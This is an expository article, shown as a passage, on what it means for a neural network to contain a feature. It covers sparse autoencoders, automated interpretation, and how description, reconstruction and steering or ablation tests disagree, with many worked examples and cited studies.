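# What it means for a neural network to contain a feature when the tests for features disagree

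## Activations, directions and three tests for a feature

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a property that a neural network encodes in its internal state, such as whether a passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and for the part of the internal state that encodes it. Features are the basic unit of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by studying the computations inside it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported features for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and deception inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. They also cautioned against reading much into the mere existence of a deception feature, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

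Claims like these are based on tests that measure different things. Understanding what each test measures requires a rough picture of what happens inside a language model.

### Layers, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It works through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector, often thousands of numbers long, for every token position, and this vector is the activation, or hidden state, at that layer and position. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to what was there before:

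$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

A neuron is one coordinate of the vector in the middle of an MLP. A direction is a unit vector $v$ in the space of activations, and a neuron is the special case in which $v$ has a 1 in one place and zeros everywhere else. Researchers can use a direction to read an activation $h$ or to change it. The dot product $v \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ points along $v$, and adding a multiple of $v$ to $h$ changes the activation.

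Many researchers assume that concepts correspond to directions. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

### The trouble with single neurons

Neurons were the obvious unit to study first, and some are easy to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one particular orientation. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to unrelated things like this are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English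 dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to follow, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for twenty-five connections between meanings.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore give each of many features its own nearly separate direction, provided that few of them are present at once. This causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a tiny network that had to represent five features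 in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity (each feature absent four times out of five), it kept four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

It is still a hypothesis that large language models do the same, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes. Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the network predicts A's token correctly and guesses among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of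 $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, although nothing is in superposition.

The case against neurons has also weakened recently. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 MLP neurons account for almost all of how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to their subjects. They studied the neurons themselves, whereas earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, where no coordinate is special. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that neurons are about as interpretable as learned units at their strongest activations, but that their meanings mix again over the wider range of activations. Neurons are therefore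 still candidates for features, but most of the evidence about how tests for features disagree concerns the units researchers have used instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns an activation into a long list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each entry in the list belongs to one unit, a latent. The encoder computes the value of latent $i$ as

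$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is a vector, $b_i$ is a number, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. The decoder then adds up the contributions of the active latents:

$$\hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

Here $c$ is a fixed vector and $d_i$ is the vector for latent $i$. Training pushes $\hat{h}$ towards $h$ while keeping few latents active. The latents and their vectors form the SAE's dictionary. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, and on average fewer than 300 were active per token.

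Each latent therefore has two vectors. The encoder vector $w_i$ determines which activations switch the latent on, and the decoder vector $d_i$ determines what the latent adds to the rebuilt activation. The equations don't require the two vectors to be equal. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and $w = (1, 0)$, $b = 0$ and $d = (0.8, 0.6)$. For the activation $(2, 1)$, the latent has the value 2 and contributes $(1.6, 1.2)$. It adds 1.2 to the second coordinate of the rebuilt activation, even though the second coordinate of the original activation doesn't affect the latent's value. Templeton and colleagues use "feature direction" to mean the decoder vector scaled to unit length.

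They also call the latents "features", as many papers do. The glossary of *A is for Absorption* (2024) uses "latent" for the unit and "feature" for a concept that the unit "may or may not represent". That usage is safer here because the dispute is over whether a latent should be called a feature.

### Probes, steering and ablation

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on labelled examples to predict a property from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but it doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

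Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activation while the network runs:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength. The direction $v$ can be a latent's decoder vector. It can also be the average difference between activations on texts that have the property and activations on texts that lack it, as *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes.

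Ablation removes a unit's contribution by setting the unit either to zero or to its average over a body of text. Setting it to zero is simpler, but can produce activations unlike any the network ordinarily computes. Arora and colleagues use the average in their main experiments.

### Three tests and one imaginary latent

Bricken and colleagues set three conditions for a useful decomposition of a network. People should be able to describe when each unit is active, the units should together explain much of what the layer does, and changing a unit should have effects consistent with the description of when it is active. Researchers now have a test for each condition and often apply the tests separately.

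The description test checks whether a short description of a unit predicts which inputs activate it. The reconstruction test checks whether the unit belongs to a sparse set that rebuilds the activations with little error. The control test checks whether changing the unit changes the network's output in the way its description predicts.

Suppose researchers label a latent "rain". A colleague who sees only the label predicts which of a hundred new passages will activate the latent, and gets ninety-five right. The dictionary reconstructs the network's activations closely using about fifty latents at a time, and leaving out the rain latent makes the reconstruction noticeably worse for passages about rain. When the researchers steer with the latent's decoder vector as the model continues a story about a woman opening her front door, the model writes about puddles and wet coats, and when they ablate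 the latent, "umbrella" becomes a less likely ending for "It's pouring, so take an". All three tests agree, and few researchers would doubt that the network has a rain feature.

In another case, the first two results are the same but the third is different. The latent still picks out rainy passages and helps reconstruct the activations. But steering with it doesn't change the story until the steering is so strong that the text becomes incoherent, and ablating it doesn't change the probability of "umbrella". An engineer could use this latent to find text about rain, but not to stop the model from mentioning rain.

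Some real latents do well on both description and control, while others do well on only one. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet did well on both. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand of the latent's activations against its label, and the strong activations all matched well. When they fixed the latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent from an early layer of Google's Gemma 2 models that activates on the word "primary". Moderate steering does not bring the word into the text, and heavy steering makes the model write "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from "primary". Steering with a latent from a later layer makes the model work hair smoothly into a story, although the tokens that activate this latent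 most strongly are not the hair words it promotes.

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several criteria to judge a related ideal, a unit with a single meaning. These include a coherent set of inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and a unit can meet one criterion and fail another.

### What the word "feature" refers to

Whether the second rain latent is a feature depends partly on the definition, and published definitions differ on what kind of thing a feature is. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as "a human-interpretable input property that is encoded in LM activations", which makes it a property of the text. *Position* (2025), a paper on using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines it as "one of many numerical values used to represent an input",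 which is a number inside the network and need not be interpretable. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) defines it as "a unit of data that is useful for future computations". A latent with no later use would seem not to qualify under that definition, even if its label fits well.

Barez and colleagues go further and include two of the tests in their definition. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that is both "predictive of, and causally relevant to" a concept. The second rain latent is not a feature under this definition, unless an untried intervention would reveal an effect.

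Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that people understand, leaves out properties a network might learn that people don't yet understand. They loosely settled on the third, a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They acknowledged that this definition was slightly circular and advised against committing to any definition too early.

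The meaning of "feature" can also shift within a single paper. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on interpretability and the philosophy of cognitive science, collects examples. Olah and colleagues use the word for parts of the network when they write that early layers "contain features like edge or curve detectors", but for parts of dogs when they write elsewhere of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads".

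*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends a standard philosophical remedy for this confusion, which is to separate the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, and the content is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. For the imaginary latent, the content is rain, and the candidate vehicles include the direction the encoder reads and the direction the decoder writes along. This distinction lets researchers ask what a network represents without also asking which part of it does the representing.

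It does not settle the case of the second rain latent, because it leaves open what gives a vehicle its content. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a state's content might depend on the inputs that produce it or on the behaviour it leads to. The description test uses the inputs, and the control test uses the behaviour. A reader's comment on the essay similarly distinguishes features that researchers find by their "local statistical properties" from features that they find by their "impact on the entire computation". The second rain latent is a feature of the first kind but, as far as the experiments show, not of the second. When the tests disagree, is one of them wrong about a single thing, or are there several things to find?

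## Features as what a unit responds to

The description test treats a latent as a detector. People can write and check descriptions by hand for a few dozen latents, but a dictionary may hold millions, so language models now write and check most descriptions. Researchers call this automated interpretation.

### How automated interpretation works

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical version. They drew 200 latents at random from each SAE and took each one through four steps:

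1. Collect up to 15 passages on which the latent activates most strongly.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what the passages share, such as "sentiment terms".
3. Assemble 100 test passages, 50 that activate the latent at varying strengths and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Give a separate language model only the description, and ask it which test passages activate the latent.

The score is the share of correct answers, a measure that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also uses. If the model correctly marks 45 of the 50 active passages and 40 of the 50 inactive ones, the score is 85 out of 100, or 0.85. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, guessing gives a score of about 0.5.

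*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces the method to a 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described each neuron and then predicted its activation on every token, from 0 to 10. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL reached 0.8. Predicting a number for every token is expensive, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced two cheaper tasks. In detection, a language model picks out the passages that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens highlighted and judges whether those tokens activate the latent. Zhang and Wang put the cost at about \$1,300 for 1.5 million latents, compared with roughly \$200,000 for earlier methods.

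### What a high score can hide

A description's recall is the share of the latent's activations that it covers. Its precision is the share of passages fitting the description that activate the latent. Suppose a latent responds to "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" has perfect recall, because every activating passage contains the word, but poor precision, because phrases such as "bus stop" don't activate the latent. This error barely affects the test result, because random passages seldom contain "stop", so the model correctly marks nearly all of them as inactive. Zhang and Wang take the example from a later OpenAI paper, which criticised the original scores for rewarding descriptions that are too broad.

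Splitting the test passages evenly between active and inactive ones also makes descriptions of rare latents look better than they would on ordinary text. Suppose a model using the description correctly classifies 90 per cent of active passages and 90 per cent of inactive ones, for a score of 0.9. If the latent activates on one passage in a thousand, then 100,000 ordinary passages include 100 that activate it. The model labels 90 of these as active, but it also labels 9,990 of the other 99,900 as active, so fewer than one in a hundred of its positive predictions are correct.

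The description also depends on which examples are used in the first step. A description written from the strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones, which are usually far more common. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports significantly better scores when the examples come from the whole range of activations. Bricken and colleagues suspected that some of their latents had further meanings at low activations.

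### From a score to a feature

A high score means that a description predicts when a latent activates. A label such as "rain" implies more, namely that the network represents rain. Getting from one to the other takes at least four further premises:

- The test passages are representative, so a description that works on them will work elsewhere.
- The latent responds to the concept in the label, and not to something that usually accompanies it.
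- The latent's behaviour reflects something the network learned.
- One description fits the latent across its whole range of activation.

Researchers have found cases in which each of these is false.

### Coffee and coffins

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with machine-written labels. Some latents fit their labels. One from layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", activated on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the favourite drink the model named from a margarita to coffee.

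A latent from layer 29 had almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it activated on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Several others had similar problems:

| Label | What the latent responds to |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | the token "coff", as in "coffee" and "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | the letters "mor", as in "morsel" and "morals" |
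| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | the word "exposure", even in photography |
| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | more than 96 per cent of all tokens |

The test passages for the coffee label are not representative. "Coffee" is much more common than "coffin" in ordinary text, so a random sample would probably contain few passages that show that the label is wrong. The climate label has a different sampling problem. Its latent is almost always active, so there are hardly any passages where it is inactive to test the label on.

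In the coffee case, the problem is more with the label than with the latent. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the latent while the model completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". If the label were "the token 'coff'", the latent would pass both the description test and the control test. This doesn't reassure Ronge and colleagues, because SAEs were meant to find human concepts rather than strings of letters. They chose their examples by hand and lacked the resources for a representative survey, so we don't know how often such labels occur.

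### Words that accompany reasoning

A larger or better sample would show that the coffee label is wrong, because coffins also turn up in ordinary text. The problem is harder when a concept and a word nearly always occur together. For example, step-by-step solutions to problems contain both reasoning and phrases like "wait", "therefore" and "let's break this down".

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to separate the two. They ranked latents by how much more strongly each activated on worked solutions than on general web text, and took the top 100 for each combination of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into web text. Across 22 combinations, this raised the activation of between 45 and 90 per cent of the latents, including small effects. In the main experiments,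 on 14 combinations, the effect was large for between 23 and 66 per cent.

Ma and colleagues then examined 248 latents that had not responded to the inserted tokens. They had Gemini 3 Pro write text that contained no reasoning but would activate each latent, and paraphrase worked solutions so that the latent would barely activate. It found counterexamples of both kinds for every latent, and they classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. This is a severe standard, because the model had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, and a determined search would probably find some for almost any label. We also can't tell from a handful of exceptions how often the label is wrong. The insertion experiment is stronger evidence, because the same few tokens raised activations across many ordinary passages.

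There is also a theoretical reason to expect SAEs to pick up the words. Ma and colleagues model an activation on reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction for a cue word such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector that differs from one piece of reasoning to the next and spreads over $k-1$ other directions. The SAE pays a penalty $\lambda$ for each unit of activation in its code. When the directions are at right angles, the best code shrinks each coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller than that to zero. Suppose $a = b = 1$, there are 100 other directions, and $\lambda = 0.6$. The cue word's coordinate shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The other coordinates have a typical size of 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.3, so nearly all of them vanish, even though together they contribute as much to the squared length of the activation as the cue word does.

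However, the model assumes that different pieces of reasoning share no direction apart from the cue. If they shared another, an SAE could keep it just as easily. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

Some SAEs do seem to detect more than wording. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) compares SAEs that work on single tokens with ones that work on longer chunks of text. One of its tests removes the verbal cues from a passage but keeps the reasoning. For backtracking, which means abandoning one approach and trying another, a chunk-level latent still detected 66 per cent of the passages, while both token-level SAEs detected fewer than 5 per cent. The paper also reports the opposite test, which keeps the cues and removes the reasoning. "Backtracking" is a better label for a latent than "the word 'wait'" only if the latent passes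 both tests.

### Latents from untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a well-described latent reflects something the network learned. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the normal model and on several versions with random weights, including the model before any training. They also built a control in which every occurrence of a word received a new random vector, so the network could not consistently tell words apart.

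They scored 100 latents from each SAE by fuzzing, using Llama 3.1 70B to write the descriptions and judge the examples. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low. That fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that the scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

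A random network can score well because it still gives the same word a similar vector each time. Its layers scramble that vector but don't erase it, so an SAE can devote a latent to a single word, and a latent like that is easy to describe. One latent from a fully randomised network activated on "Stark" in Tony Stark, in the name of a lighting company and in the town of Starkville, Mississippi. (The language model described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something.)

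Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents responded to many different tokens while still matching their descriptions. In random networks, latents that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. An average score doesn't show this difference, because a latent for one word and a latent for an abstract idea can get the same score. Heap and colleagues say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing from trained networks, but they recommend comparing every set of scores with a random baseline.

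Korznikov and colleagues later randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network, using Gemma 2 2B. In their best-known comparison, they forced each decoder vector to stay near a random starting point, and the average score fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. This is weaker evidence against the description test than it seems, because training could still freely adjust the encoder vectors, which determine what activates each latent. When they fixed the encoder vectors at random values instead, only about 30 per cent of the latents scored above 0.7. Training the encoder vectors therefore improves the score, although a fair number of random directions are also describable.

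The choice of score also matters. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares several scores on SAEs for the image model CLIP. When an untrained SAE or random activations replaced the trained SAE, an existing score for whether a latent has a single meaning hardly changed, but a score that matched latents to people's annotations of the images dropped sharply.

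### Scoring the order of activations

The remaining premise is that one description fits a latent at every activation strength. Yes-or-no scoring can't test this, because it treats weak and strong activations alike. Zhang and Wang propose a ranking task called DAME, short for Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation. The judge reads a description of at most 15 words and ranks three passages with low, medium and high activation. The score is the share of questions where the judge gets the order exactly right, and guessing would give one in six.

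To check the method, Zhang and Wang made 80 artificial latents and gave each a correct description and one that swapped the medium and high activations. DAME scored the correct description higher in all 80 cases, while yes-or-no scoring did so in at most 22.

DAME belongs to a wider proposal about what a dictionary is for. Zhang and Wang argue that its latents should form an "atomic interpretable unit" basis, a set of coordinates in which people can explain what the network does. Ideally each latent would stand for one concept and each concept would have one latent. The dictionary should also cover all the concepts, leave no latent unused, and activate only a few latents at a time. Latents that contribute most to the activations matter most for such explanations, so Zhang and Wang measure each latent's dominance, its share of the total activation:

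$$\rho_i(h) = \frac{|f_i(h)|}{\sum_j |f_j(h)|}$$

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. On average, the quarter of latents with the highest dominance scored 61.8 per cent, and the rest scored 64.1 per cent. The most dominant quarter scored lower in about 65 per cent of the SAEs, although two of the seven designs showed no significant gap. Zhang and Wang conclude that the most dominant latents are more likely to have several hidden meanings.

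The gap is small, and a latent can also score badly because its single meaning is hard to put into 15 words. A test on artificial data gives better support because it needs no language model as judge. Zhang and Wang built activations from 128 known concepts, and in 71 of 105 SAEs the most dominant latents matched a single concept significantly less cleanly than the other latents did. They also point out that description scores in general don't measure how many meanings a latent has. A latent with five unrelated meanings can score well if its description lists all five, which is one reason for DAME's word limit.

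They also found a pair of latents that count as two features by what activates them, but nearly as one by their effect on the model's output. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent activates on "the" and the other on possessive words such as "whose". In a sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. The changes in output from adding each latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.94.

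### Why responding to the right inputs still matters

A defender of the description test can accept all these cases and still hold that responding to the right inputs is necessary for representing them. If the activation along a direction were the same whether or not a passage mentioned rain, later layers could not use that direction to tell the passages apart. Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben that includes this requirement. Under this definition, a part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the model's prediction. The first condition must also require some selectivity, because otherwise the "climate change" latent, which is active on 96 per cent of tokens, would easily meet it.

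On this view, a failed description test is informative even though a passed one proves little. A latent that does not activate when reasoning is expressed in unfamiliar words is not, by itself, a detector of reasoning. The network may still represent reasoning, because the information could be spread over many latents, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge.

The requirement is also harder to apply to latents that concern what the model is about to write. The right inputs for Arad and colleagues' hair latent might be passages in which hair is likely to come up next. The tokens that activate it most are not hair words, so a description based on them would miss this. Arad and colleagues therefore score a latent's inputs and its effects on the output separately.

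## Features as parts of a good reconstruction

A latent can fit its description perfectly and still account for almost nothing that a layer computes. The reconstruction test guards against this by starting from the layer's activations. If activations are sums of a few features, a dictionary that rebuilds them from a few latents should contain those features. Korznikov and colleagues call this a fundamental premise of SAEs. The inference holds only if there is one good way to rebuild the activations, and most of the evidence suggests there are many.

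### How the test works

In its standard form, SAE training minimises the sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(h) = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, the total activation of the latents multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. Decoder vectors normally have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on how many latents can be active. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero.

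Researchers score the result in two main ways. Explained variance compares the error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the average activation scores 0. This score treats all variation alike, although a direction that varies little may strongly affect the network's output. The other score, loss recovered, measures how much worse the network predicts the next token when researchers replace $h$ with $\hat{h}$ and run the remaining layers. If the loss is normally 3.0, rises to 8.0 when they ablate the activation completely, and is 3.5 with the reconstruction, the SAE has recovered $(8.0 - 3.5)/(8.0 - 3.0)$, or 90 per cent.

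Both scores evaluate the dictionary as a whole. Researchers can delete one latent and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes, which shows that the latent contributes to reconstruction in that dictionary. But a different dictionary without that latent might reconstruct just as well.

### Cubes and eggs

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose a network sorts pictures of red cubes, blue cubes, red eggs and blue eggs. One layer records colour in the first coordinate (1 for red, −1 for blue) and shape in the second (1 for cube, −1 for egg), and the next layer reads the two coordinates separately. The network therefore computes with colour and shape. Two dictionaries of four latents each can rebuild its activations:

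| | Property dictionary | Object dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | red, blue, cube, egg | red cube, blue cube, red egg, blue egg |
| Decoder vectors | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1), each divided by √2 |
| Code for a red cube | red = 1, cube = 1 | red cube = √2 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation | 2 | about 1.41 |
| Error | 0 | 0 |

Both dictionaries have an explained variance of 1. Their loss recovered is also 1, because the next layer receives exactly the same vector either way. The description test can't separate them, because "red" and "red cube" are both accurate labels. Only the sparsity penalty distinguishes them, and it is lower for the object dictionary, whose latents are not the variables the network computes with.

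The sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations only when the combined properties often occur together at similar strengths. For an activation $(x, y)$, the penalty is $|x| + |y|$ in the property code and $\sqrt{2}$ times the larger of $|x|$ and $|y|$ in the object code. For a red object with only a faintly cubic shape, at $(1, 0.2)$, the penalty is 1.2 in the property code and 1.41 in the object code. How often properties occur together is a fact about the training text, and later layers may still use them separately.

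The size of the dictionary also matters, because a large dictionary has room for combinations of properties that a small one doesn't, and so may be further from the units the network uses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example with three colours and three shapes, where six latents cover the properties and nine cover the combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, the properties take 20 latents and the combinations take 100.

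### Splitting and composition

In real dictionaries, one latent can become several as the dictionary grows, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, that became three latents in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting can be harmless, as in Barez and colleagues' example of a latent for "bank" that divides into "investment bank" and "river bank".

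Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries only make finer distinctions. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If adding a latent reduced the error, it carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it increased the error, the smaller dictionary already represented the same information, and the new latent could replace one or more existing ones. They found both kinds of latent. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had a latent for "make sure" that had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768.

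Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller ones, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of the first to split such latents into parts. The second SAE described each vector with about four of its own 2,304 units. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into units for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with "E". Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

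This is good evidence that many latents can be divided into parts, but weaker evidence that those parts are units the network itself uses, because the second SAE, like the first, is trained to produce sparse codes, and it explains only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors.

### Absorption

The sparsity penalty sometimes keeps an otherwise good latent off when it should be active. Suppose a network has a direction $p$ for words that start with S, and the word "short" adds its own direction $q$ at right angles to $p$. The activation for "short" is then $p + q$. Separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" incur a total penalty of 2, while a single latent along $(p + q)/\sqrt{2}$ incurs 1.41, as in the cube example. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that includes the S direction, and an S latent that stays off for this one word. *A is for Absorption* calls this effect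 feature absorption.

The paper first produces the effect in artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbing solution when one occurred only with another.

The same pattern appeared in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. A latent that seemed to detect words starting with S didn't activate on "short", although a probe could read the first letter from the activation and the model could name it. A latent for "short" activated instead. Its decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the S latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating it affected the model's choice of first letter far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when the experimenters first removed the probe's direction from the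 latent.

The network therefore had an S direction and used it, yet the latent for that direction missed a clear case. Reconstruction scores don't reveal this miss, because the absorbing code rebuilds the activation just as well. Finding it required a probe and an ablation. *A is for Absorption* found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, with more in wider and sparser dictionaries. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measurement to partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. *C²R* (2026) treats splitting and absorption as one problem, in which several latents share a concept's direction, and adds a training penalty against such sharing.

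### Training the same SAE twice

If a dictionary lists the network's features, training it again should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

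Separate runs shared only 42 per cent of their latents in SAEs with about 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent in SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run. Some of these had good descriptions. One, labelled as abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, had a description score of 0.87, but its similarity to its partner in another run was only 0.10.

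*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust to the choice of random seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference from their own results partly to the earlier SAEs being smaller and using ReLU with a sparsity penalty. In their own experiments, ReLU SAEs also agreed more closely across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

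In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many other runs contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off. These figures are more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, but the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule ignored the encoder vectors.

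Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents activate less often. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both explained variance and next-token prediction. The unstable latents also tended to respond more to surface forms. Substrings were mentioned in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

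An unstable latent may still reflect something in the network. If many features lie in one plane, several sets of directions can reconstruct the same points about equally well, and which set a run finds depends on its starting weights. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 80 artificial features in general positions and 20 in a shared plane. The 80 were recovered in nearly every run, but those in the plane were recovered only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the unstable latents from one run spanned a subspace close to that of the unstable latents from another.

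That subspace is not very specific, though. By one measure, its effective dimension is about 60 per cent of the dimension of the whole activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues also don't claim that every unstable latent has this origin.

### The same dictionary with different codes

Even if training produces the same dictionary every time, that dictionary may not determine which latents are active. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any suitable encoder can be replaced by another that reconstructs the activations equally accurately but activates different latents for some inputs.

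Putting all eight latents from the cube example into one dictionary gives a simple case. One encoder can represent a red cube as "red" plus "cube", and another can use "red cube" alone. Nelson and colleagues show that codes are nearly unique when the dictionary roughly preserves lengths. For any code $z$ that uses only latents active on one or other of two inputs, with $D$ standing for the matrix of decoder vectors, they require

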